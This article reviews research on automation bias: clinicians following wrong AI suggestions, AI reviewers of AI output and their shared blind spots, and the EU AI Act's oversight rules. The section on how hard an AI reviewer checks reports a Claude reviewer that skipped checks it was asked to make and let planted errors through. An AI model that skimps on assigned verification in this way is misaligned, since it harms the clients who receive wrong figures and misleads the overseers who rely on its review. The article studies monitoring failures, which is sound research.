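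| Block | Correct AI labels | Normal sounds labelled abnormal | Abnormal sounds labelled normal | Physicians' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 81.5% |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 3 | 1 | above 60% |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 2 | above 50% |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 5 | 5 | 58.3% |

In the first block, a physician who accepted every label would have scored 90%. The average score was lower because participants rejected between about 10% and 21% of the correct labels, depending on how many participants caught the one wrong label.

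From the second block on, the physicians did better than the AI but worse than they would have done without it. Half of them recorded an answer before seeing the AI's label, and the accuracy of those unaided answers did not change significantly over the four blocks. The physicians kept their ability to classify heart sounds, but the AI led them to change answers they had got right.

In the last block every label was wrong, so the physicians' accuracy, 58%, was also the share of wrong labels they caught. Random guessing would have given 50%. A physician who realised that every label was wrong could have scored 100% by reversing them all.

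After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the aid had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 (37.5%) when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the aid fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although the aid had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. The physicians' confidence in their own answers fell by about as much, from 3.39 to 3.04. Among those who judged first, confidence in their unaided answers started falling before trust in the aid did. They seem to have responded to the growing number of disagreements with the aid partly by doubting themselves.

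### The test of cognitive forcing

The experiment also tested cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes reviewers think for themselves. Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned 24 participants to see the AI's label before listening to the recording. The other 24 had to listen, classify the sound and rate their confidence before the label appeared, and could then change their answer. The researchers expected the group that judged first to catch more of the AI's mistakes.

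Judging before seeing the label made no difference to overall accuracy. In the last block, the group that judged first scored 52%, while the group that saw the label first scored 65%. Judging first didn't help people notice the failure either. Three people in each group mentioned it unprompted, and when asked directly, 8 people who had judged first reported it, compared with 10 who had seen the label first.

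The lower accuracy in the last block is weak evidence that judging first makes doctors worse. The gap of 12.5 percentage points is little more than one recording per person, and a rough 95% interval from the published averages and spreads runs from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The significant result (p = 0.037) was for whether the two groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks, which is a broader question than whether they differed in the last one. The study does give good reason to doubt that judging first is a reliable safeguard.

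### Trainees and a sudden failure

Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents working under supervision, and only 11 were experienced doctors. Schlicker and colleagues found that experience did not affect the results, but a sample with 11 experienced doctors could easily miss a moderate effect. Few participants were heart specialists, and on average the participants rated their own skill with a stethoscope at the middle of the scale.

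The AI's accuracy also fell from 90% to zero within 40 cases, a drop few real systems show. In the last block, the researchers paired the sound with graphs from a different recording as a further clue that something was wrong, which makes that block harder to interpret. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have played a part, although the steady unaided accuracy counts against that.

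A complete failure should be easier to spot than a slight one, so it is worrying that so few participants noticed. But a hospital doctor would have months to get to know the system and would sometimes learn how patients fared, whereas the experiment gave no feedback on which answers were right. The participants also could not check the patient for breathlessness or order a scan when they disagreed with the aid. They knew only the person's sex, age group and where on the chest the recording came from.

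Experience with the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests that months of use may not be enough to show clinicians how often a tool fails. Sánchez reports that hundreds of American hospitals used the model before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, which makes a failure rate hard to notice, so Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to monitor performance across many patients.

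### Wrong suggestions in mammography

An earlier experiment had already shown that specialists follow wrong suggestions in their own field. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists, who assigned each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. An apparent AI product suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

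| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so they differed mainly in how well they resisted wrong ones. Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, though a wrong grade does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. The right-hand column gives a minimum for how often radiologists caught a wrong suggestion, because they could reject it and then choose another wrong category.

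The researchers invented the suggestions themselves and told the radiologists they came from a new AI system. This was a sensible way to control the errors, but it means the study measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI. The error rate of 12 in 40 is also far higher than that of real screening systems, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but its percentages should not be assumed to hold in a clinic.

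Readers can also be misled when an AI marks nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study that tracked readers' eyes as they examined mammograms. Of the cancers the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% without AI and 39% with it. With AI, readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. The study had only ten readers, all from Britain's National Health Service, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of images with many AI errors. Still, it suggests that readers miss these cancers because they pay less attention to unmarked areas, and so may never see the evidence that would contradict the AI.

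### Bad advice from a language model

A chatbot can give reasons for a wrong diagnosis, and checking them may take a doctor as much work as reaching a diagnosis alone. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

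Physicians who received sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the flawed group received sound advice on half of its cases. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole gap of 14.4 points came from the other three cases, and the physicians given wrong advice got about 62% of those right. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

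But automation bias may not account for all of the gap. The comparison group had correct recommendations, which presumably helped. A physician who caught every planted error would still have lacked that help and might have scored lower for that reason alone. Measuring the harm from the faulty recommendations would take a third group with no AI. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so although 20 hours of training did not prevent the problem, it may have reduced it.

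Other studies do include an unaided comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI support lowered accuracy below the unaided level. Correct support raised the chance of a right decision tenfold, though this figure presumably refers to odds. The source of the advice may not matter much, as with the labels on pairs of faces. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

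### Errors in drafted messages

Doctors in many health systems now receive AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors correct the mistakes in these drafts. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission.

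On average, the physicians corrected only about a third of the faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician fixed all four. Yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use, so a user satisfaction survey would have given a hospital little warning of the problem.

The estimate is rough because it is based on only four errors and 20 doctors. It is also unclear how often such errors reach patients, since clinicians can discard a draft and write their own reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from computer logs that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts. This limits how many errors can reach patients, but it does not show that clinicians discard the right drafts. A fluent draft with one wrong fact may look more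 usable than a clumsy but correct one.

Careful checking also takes time, which the drafts were meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing an AI's reply than writing their own. A health system that staffs its clinics on the expectation that drafts will save time could leave reviewers no time to correct them.

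### Gains in real screening

In contrast to these experiments, there is strong evidence that AI improves the work of doctors who use it in screening. Sánchez reports the interim and final results of the Swedish mammography trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. The software sent low- and intermediate-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas.

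With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. But a method that finds more cancers overall could still miss more of the dangerous ones. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before or around the time the next screening was due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign of harm. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

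This trial is much better evidence about patients than any experiment with planted errors, though it covered only one national programme and one AI system and did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Still, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites non-randomised studies in which AI support raised detection by 17% and 18%. In a colonoscopy trial described by Sánchez, software that points out suspicious growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

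The results for open-ended diagnosis are weaker. In a trial of 50 physicians that Sánchez also describes, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Here the AI's advice was mostly good, but the physicians failed to benefit from it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks.

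### How both results can be true

A screening programme can improve overall even if its radiologists become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The table below combines the sensitivities from the Swedish trial and the eye-tracking study with an illustrative assumption that the AI marks 90 of every 100 cancers.

| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cancers that the AI marks | 67 | 77 |
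| 10 cancers that the AI misses | 7 | 4 |
| All 100 cancers | 74 | 81 |

The programme finds seven more cancers, but it misses three women's cancers that a radiologist working without AI would have found. The Swedish trial could not have revealed missed cancers like these, because it compared totals. The real number missed may be smaller, since the eye-tracking study used an artificial test.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured both sides of this balance in one experiment. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. Each person received ten correct AI predictions and two wrong ones. Among those who also got an explanation written by a language model, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. The average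 follows from how often each happened:

average change = (10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1) ≈ +7.7 points

Each wrong prediction lowered accuracy more than a correct one raised it, but correct predictions were five times as common. If neither effect changed in size, the AI would have to be wrong about 39% of the time before the average benefit disappeared. An organisation that monitors only overall accuracy will therefore see an improvement while the AI works well, and may not learn how few of the AI's errors its reviewers catch until the AI starts to fail, as it did in the heart-sound experiment.

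Long use of AI might weaken doctors' own skills. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. When working without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised and covered only three months before and three months after the introduction, so a change in patients could explain the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, they would also be less able to find what the AI misses.

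### When judging first helps

The hope that cognitive forcing would protect doctors came partly from experiments on other tasks. Schlicker and colleagues cite *To trust or to think* (2021), in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier meal ingredients with advice from an AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, while others had to wait or ask for it. Overall, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these procedures than with ordinary explanations, but they liked the most effective procedures least. De Jong and colleagues reported in 2025 that partial explanations, which leave users to complete the reasoning, also reduced over-reliance.

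Xu and colleagues had 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin diseases from photographs to test whether it matters when they see an AI's suggestion. Some diagnosed each case before seeing the suggestion, while others saw it first and then reconsidered with it hidden. The two groups' final accuracy did not differ. Physicians who saw the AI's suggestion first were more often "deferential", meaning they were right only on cases where the AI was right. The increase was largest, 19 points, among those who also saw a language model's explanation.

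Xu and colleagues call this "clear evidence" for having clinicians judge first, which is too strong given the equal accuracy. Their measure also makes deference hard to distinguish from lack of skill. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time without AI, and each saw only two or three wrong suggestions. A physician who ignored the AI could easily have got all of those cases wrong, and would then have been counted as deferential.

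The study also found that wrong suggestions barely reduced the physicians' accuracy, but this is less encouraging than it sounds because their accuracy was already low and had little room to fall. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* attributes the small drop to the protective effect of expertise. Expertise may partly explain it, since medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did on the same task.

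Part of the disagreement between studies may come from what a first judgement can do. It stops the AI's answer from shaping how a doctor hears a heartbeat or sees a rash. It does not help the doctor decide whom to believe when the two answers conflict, and in the heart-sound experiment the advertised accuracy pointed the wrong way. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their errors are independent. When they disagree about whether a sound is normal, exactly one of them is right:

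AI right, physician wrong: 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192

Physician right, AI wrong: 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032

An AI that was 96% accurate would be right in six of every seven disagreements, so a physician who believed that figure had good reason to defer to the AI. The mistake was to keep believing the figure, because an AI that accurate would have disagreed with this physician on only about two of every ten recordings. The AI in the last block would have disagreed on about eight. Physicians who judged first could have counted their disagreements and seen that something had changed, but nobody had asked them to.

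The tasks differed as well. People choosing ingredients could compare an explanation with a picture of the meal. The heart-sound aid gave no reasons for its labels, so a physician who disagreed could do little but replay the recording and look at its graphs again. The group that saw the label first also had to listen, answer and rate its confidence, which may have prompted some of the thinking that the forcing was meant to add. The child welfare teams in Douglas County, who almost never changed a decision after seeing a risk score, could compare the score with the caller's account. The physicians could check the label only against the recording, its graphs and a few details about the patient.

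Giving reviewers new evidence may therefore work better than only making them think first. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases using ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a red, amber or green accuracy rating for each case. Each rating was based on the average judgement of three different language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both the benchmark figure and the ratings, the trial cannot separate the effects of the two, but only the ratings could have indicated which recommendations to doubt.

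Another option is to keep the human and AI judgements separate and have other people resolve any conflict. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a set threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Adding the AI as an independent third reader gave better results than conventional reading. The radiologists recorded their first judgements before the meeting, so the AI could not change them. In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, the physicians could revise their answers, and in the last three blocks the revised answers were less accurate than the first ones.

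## AI systems as reviewers of AI output

Many organisations now produce more AI output than people can read, so they use a second AI system to check the first. Software companies do this on the largest scale. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's AI reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) a day from outside the company. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* says its AI reviewer accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the platform.

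### When a second system helps

A second system's approval is useful evidence only if its errors differ from the first system's or if it has information that the first lacked. Using another company's model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Some of this agreement is natural because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

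Adding more reviewers doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

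effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But *SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar pattern in checks of e-commerce data, where 21 AI reviewers were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between reviewers was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so switching families helped somewhat. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

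An invented example shows how much this matters. A model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. A second model with the same error rate answers them too, and a person investigates every disagreement. If the errors are independent, the second model repeats only 10 of the 100 mistakes, and the review catches the other 90. With a correlation of 0.39, the result is very different:

chance that both are wrong = 0.1² + 0.39 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.045

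Both models are then wrong on about 45 questions, and the catch rate falls from 90% to 55%.

Giving an AI reviewer more information can help much more than using a better reviewer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an AI assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that the passages did not establish the cost. An AI reviewer that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

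Kumar and colleagues then compared three AI reviewers, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They scored each by averaging the share of faulty items it flagged and the share of sound items it left alone, so chance is 0.5. The highest score without the source was 0.587, and the lowest with it was 0.775. Acting on an uninformed review could also make answers worse. On one task, a model's answers met 84% of their requirements at first, but only 70% after the model followed the advice of a reviewer that could not see the task. When the model was simply told to revise its answers, they met 87%.

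An AI reviewer may still disregard information it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that AI reviewers often failed to follow a supplied reference answer when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. The researchers had deliberately swapped in wrong reference answers, so what the reviewers had learned was often right. But the same behavior would be dangerous when the reference records a recent change.

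Running the code is a good way around this problem because the result does not depend on either model's judgment. Trębacz and colleagues found that a GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run the code. Running the code is even more important at OpenAI because the same underlying model writes and reviews it. When the researchers cut the reviewer's thinking budget, its catch rate fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

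### Omissions in clinical notes

AI scribes turn a recorded consultation into a draft clinical note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits in which facts missing from the note made up 54% to 86% of all errors. An AI reviewer with the transcript should be able to find these omissions. To test this, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes. In each pair, one note agreed with a checked list of facts from the transcript, and the other was the same note with one error deliberately introduced. The main test used 495 pairs from 112 consultations. The error was a missing fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

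The researchers tested eight versions of an AI reviewer, all running on the same GPT-family model. The versions differed in whether they checked only accuracy or completeness as well, whether they answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether they were asked once or eight times. The first measure was how often the reviewer rated a flawed note below its correct counterpart, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 50%. The eight versions scored 79% to 94% when facts were added or altered, but 50% to 63% when facts were missing.

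A hospital has no correct copy of a note to compare it with, so the second measure was how often the reviewer flagged a note without that comparison. The best of the versions that gave a score flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of perfect notes. Two of the yes-or-no versions flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of perfect ones.

Fox and colleagues think the reason is that an omission leaves no text to check. If a note invents a physical examination, the reviewer can look for that examination in the transcript. If the note leaves out an allergy, nothing in it prompts the reviewer to look. They tried five kinds of remedy:

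| Remedy | Change in ranking of omission pairs, in percentage points | Effect on single notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about completeness as well as accuracy | +4 to +8 | More flags on flawed and perfect notes alike |
| Ask for a score instead of yes or no | +4 to +7 | Fewer flags on both |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | +1 to +5 | Little change |
| Tell the reviewer to report omissions | +5 | Catch rate rose from 13% to 26%, but false alarms stayed at 12% |
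| Let an optimisation program rewrite the prompt | −2 and +0.4 in two tests on new notes | No reliable gain |

None produced a detector that caught a useful share of the flawed notes with few false alarms. The fourth came closest, but it missed three-quarters of the flawed notes and flagged one in eight of the perfect ones.

More reasoning helped some prompts more than others. On a separate set of pairs, a high reasoning budget raised one version's score for ranking omissions from 57% to 67%, but raised a handwritten prompt's score only from 63.5% to 64.9%. Detection of added and altered facts also rose with the budget, so the gap between the two kinds of error widened, though this result is based on only 20 pairs.

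Checking for specific things that should be present worked better than searching for something missing. In one method, an AI system lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, grades their importance, and then looks for each one in the note. Flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 24.6% of notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of perfect notes. In the other method, the model lists the facts and checks them itself in response to a single prompt. With a high reasoning budget, this caught 36.9% of notes with omissions, with false alarms on 6.2% of perfect notes. The first method catches fewer omissions, but it identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can check that fact, such as an allergy, instead of rereading the whole note.

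The fact-listing methods resemble the way the researchers built the test, which may have inflated their scores, and the settings had to be adjusted for real notes from commercial scribes. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also much worse at detecting omissions than additions, so the weakness is not limited to one company's model. It did better than the GPT-family model on single notes, though, and with one ordinary prompt it caught about 20% of omissions at false-alarm rates below 4%. Human reviewers are not automatically a safe substitute. The doctors who edited AI-drafted patient messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but missed most of both.

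### Instruction files for coding agents

The AI reviewer of clinical notes had a transcript to work from, but for many documents, no source contains all the right answers. One example is the instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, that programmers write to tell AI coding agents which commands to run and which conventions to follow. No automatic test can determine whether an instruction is wise. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files and found that over 70% received no substantive review of the instructions.

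They then tested whether AI reviewers could find what people had found. The benchmark contained 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised and the researchers had checked. Three products reviewed the same changes with access to the full project: OpenCode running DeepSeek-v4-pro, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex running GPT-5.5. They recovered 3.9%, 3.2% and 1.3% of the human concerns. Grouping the study's categories gives these shares:

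| Human concern | Number | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command fails, or a fact is wrong or outdated | 402 | 4.7% | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| Something is missing | 648 | 4.2% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| The text refers to something that never existed | 38 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The instruction is trivial, unwarranted, misplaced or meant for another reader | 370 | 2.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are better at checking facts than at judging whether an instruction should exist. The comparison is right, but a catch rate of 5% on checkable facts is also very poor. References to files or commands that never existed should have been among the easiest errors to check against the project, yet no product caught any of the 38. In one case, a human criticised a folder structure because the instructions mentioned a folder that didn't exist, but OpenCode praised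 the structure.

The low figures partly reflect the scoring. An AI reviewer got no credit for a valid concern that no human had raised, and the study did not measure how many of these concerns a second human would have found. Effort also varied, since about a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters. The same kinds of tool do much better on ordinary code. Yang and colleagues cite catch rates from 20% to 77% on different benchmarks.

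Codex and Claude Code also made the same mistake. A file correctly described Java 21 as the current long-term-support version of the programming language, and both products recommended updating it because Java 25 was the latest. Yang and colleagues call Java 25 an invented version, but it became a long-term-support release in September 2025, so the two models may have checked an older file against newer facts. Either way, a person who treated their agreement as independent confirmation would have replaced a correct statement with a wrong one.

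### Peer review of scientific papers

AI reviewers look much stronger when the task is to find problems in a research paper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering or deleting text. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning caught 71 of them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught up to 60, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42. Reviewer3, a commercial tool, caught the fewest, at 30. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 a little, but GPT-5.4 caught 56 errors with high reasoning and 60 without. That small difference may be chance. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used the same method on 74 papers from eight fields, and Litvak reports that its best system caught 71.6% of the errors.

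Together, the systems in the psychology test caught 93 errors. Kohli found that nine models were little better than one, but that study used a majority vote, which discards any error that only one model finds. Pooling the systems' comments, as the psychology test did, keeps those errors but also keeps every false alarm. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right. A journal that pooled several systems could give its editors thousands of comments to sort through.

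All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For instance, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers left out inconvenient results. A careful reviewer would ask about this, because psychologists know that a paper should include such a statement.

Planted errors show what a reviewer misses, but not whether its other criticisms are any good. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the papers' official human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and backed by enough evidence.

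Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60.0% met all three standards, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper. The other two models scored 53.1% and 50.2%, close enough to the best human that the differences could be due to chance. The AI reviewers' criticisms were correct less often (82% to 86%, against 92% for the best human), but their correct criticisms were more often important. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points appeared in no human review, and roughly four in five of those were correct.

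The comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers. The researchers limited them to five points per paper, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine points and could include small corrections that lowered their average score. The comparison is still good evidence that an AI reviewer can add useful criticisms to a human review. The AI reviewers could also open the supplementary files and submitted code, which busy reviewers often leave unread. A reviewer that opened these files for the retracted cancer microbiome study might have found the columns of zeros.

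Replacing all the human reviewers would be riskier. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans, so three AI reviewers offer less variety than three people. The AI reviewers also lacked knowledge of subfield-specific methods, lost track of material spread over several files, and exaggerated minor problems. One AI reviewer covered about 27% of a human reviewer's points, and a second human covered about 26%. Since humans also miss most of each other's points, the low scores on instruction files may not reflect AI weakness alone.

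### How hard an AI reviewer checks

An AI reviewer that has the right source and can use it may still not check it. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to review short financial briefs drafted by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Each brief gave three figures for each of three companies, and some briefs contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up the correct figures one line at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client as 600 minutes, and gave the drafter's error rate.

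With these figures, a full check takes 27 minutes, and skipping it loses an average of 600 minutes multiplied by the chance of an error. Checking everything therefore saves time on average when the error rate is above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. The reviewer followed this threshold almost exactly. At a stated error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of briefs, and at 10% or more it checked every line. It rarely made a partial check, although even one lookup caught about a third of the seeded errors.

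Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 briefs, 12 of which (30%) contained an error. When its instructions stated the true error rate, the reviewer caught all 12. When they put the rate at 3%, it made no lookups for 29 of the briefs and caught 3 of the 12 errors, so 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped, and in 26 of 40 reviews the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but checked nothing.

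The reviewer was able to correct the error, and did so every time it looked up a line that exposed one. Given a 3% error rate, skipping the check was even the cheaper choice. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment were in a similar position when they deferred to an aid with an advertised accuracy of 96%. The study covers one model with explicit prices in its instructions, so other AI reviewers may weigh effort differently. But an organisation can avoid this failure by requiring a lookup for every figure, whatever the drafter's record.

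### Which checks to hand over

An AI reviewer is best suited to checks in which someone can specify what to compare with what. It can compare every figure in a brief with the company's filing, run every command in an instruction file, or look for each item on a list of facts in a clinical note. It can also suggest problems in a research paper, as long as an expert decides which ones are right. Even for these tasks, an organisation should measure what share of problems the reviewer catches in the organisation's own material, because the same products that find many bugs in code found almost none of the problems in instruction files.

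Newer models may do better on all of these tests, but Claude Opus 4.8 caught fewer of the planted errors in psychology papers than the older Opus 4.6. A more capable model may request a missing disclosure or detect that a file is out of date, but it still cannot confirm a fact that is absent from everything it can read.

Those facts have to come from someone with outside knowledge. An AI reviewer that compared the Minab target entry with the military's database would have found that they matched, even though the building had become a school. A patient may also have an allergy that nobody mentioned during the consultation. An AI reviewer can confirm that the note matches the transcript, but the doctor has to ask the patient about allergies.

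## Designing and testing human review

European law will soon require human oversight of many AI systems, but it gives little guidance on how to test whether the overseers catch errors.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, credit and public benefits. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. Developers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

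These duties do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as assessing benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices. Lawmakers delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems put into service before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

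Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard against it. The physicians in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course on language models and still did worse when given flawed advice. A reviewer at Centcom who knew about the bias would still have seen a naval base in the Minab file. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and so neglecting design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can write a warning, but it does not decide how many flags a council employee must clear in a day. However, Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, points out that a separate article of the Act requires the organisations that use these systems to ensure reviewers have competence, training, authority and support.

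Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border authorities where it would be "disproportionate", and a wrong match by police can put someone in jail. Even where the rule applies, two officers who compare the same two photographs may make the same mistake because the faces look alike.

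Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

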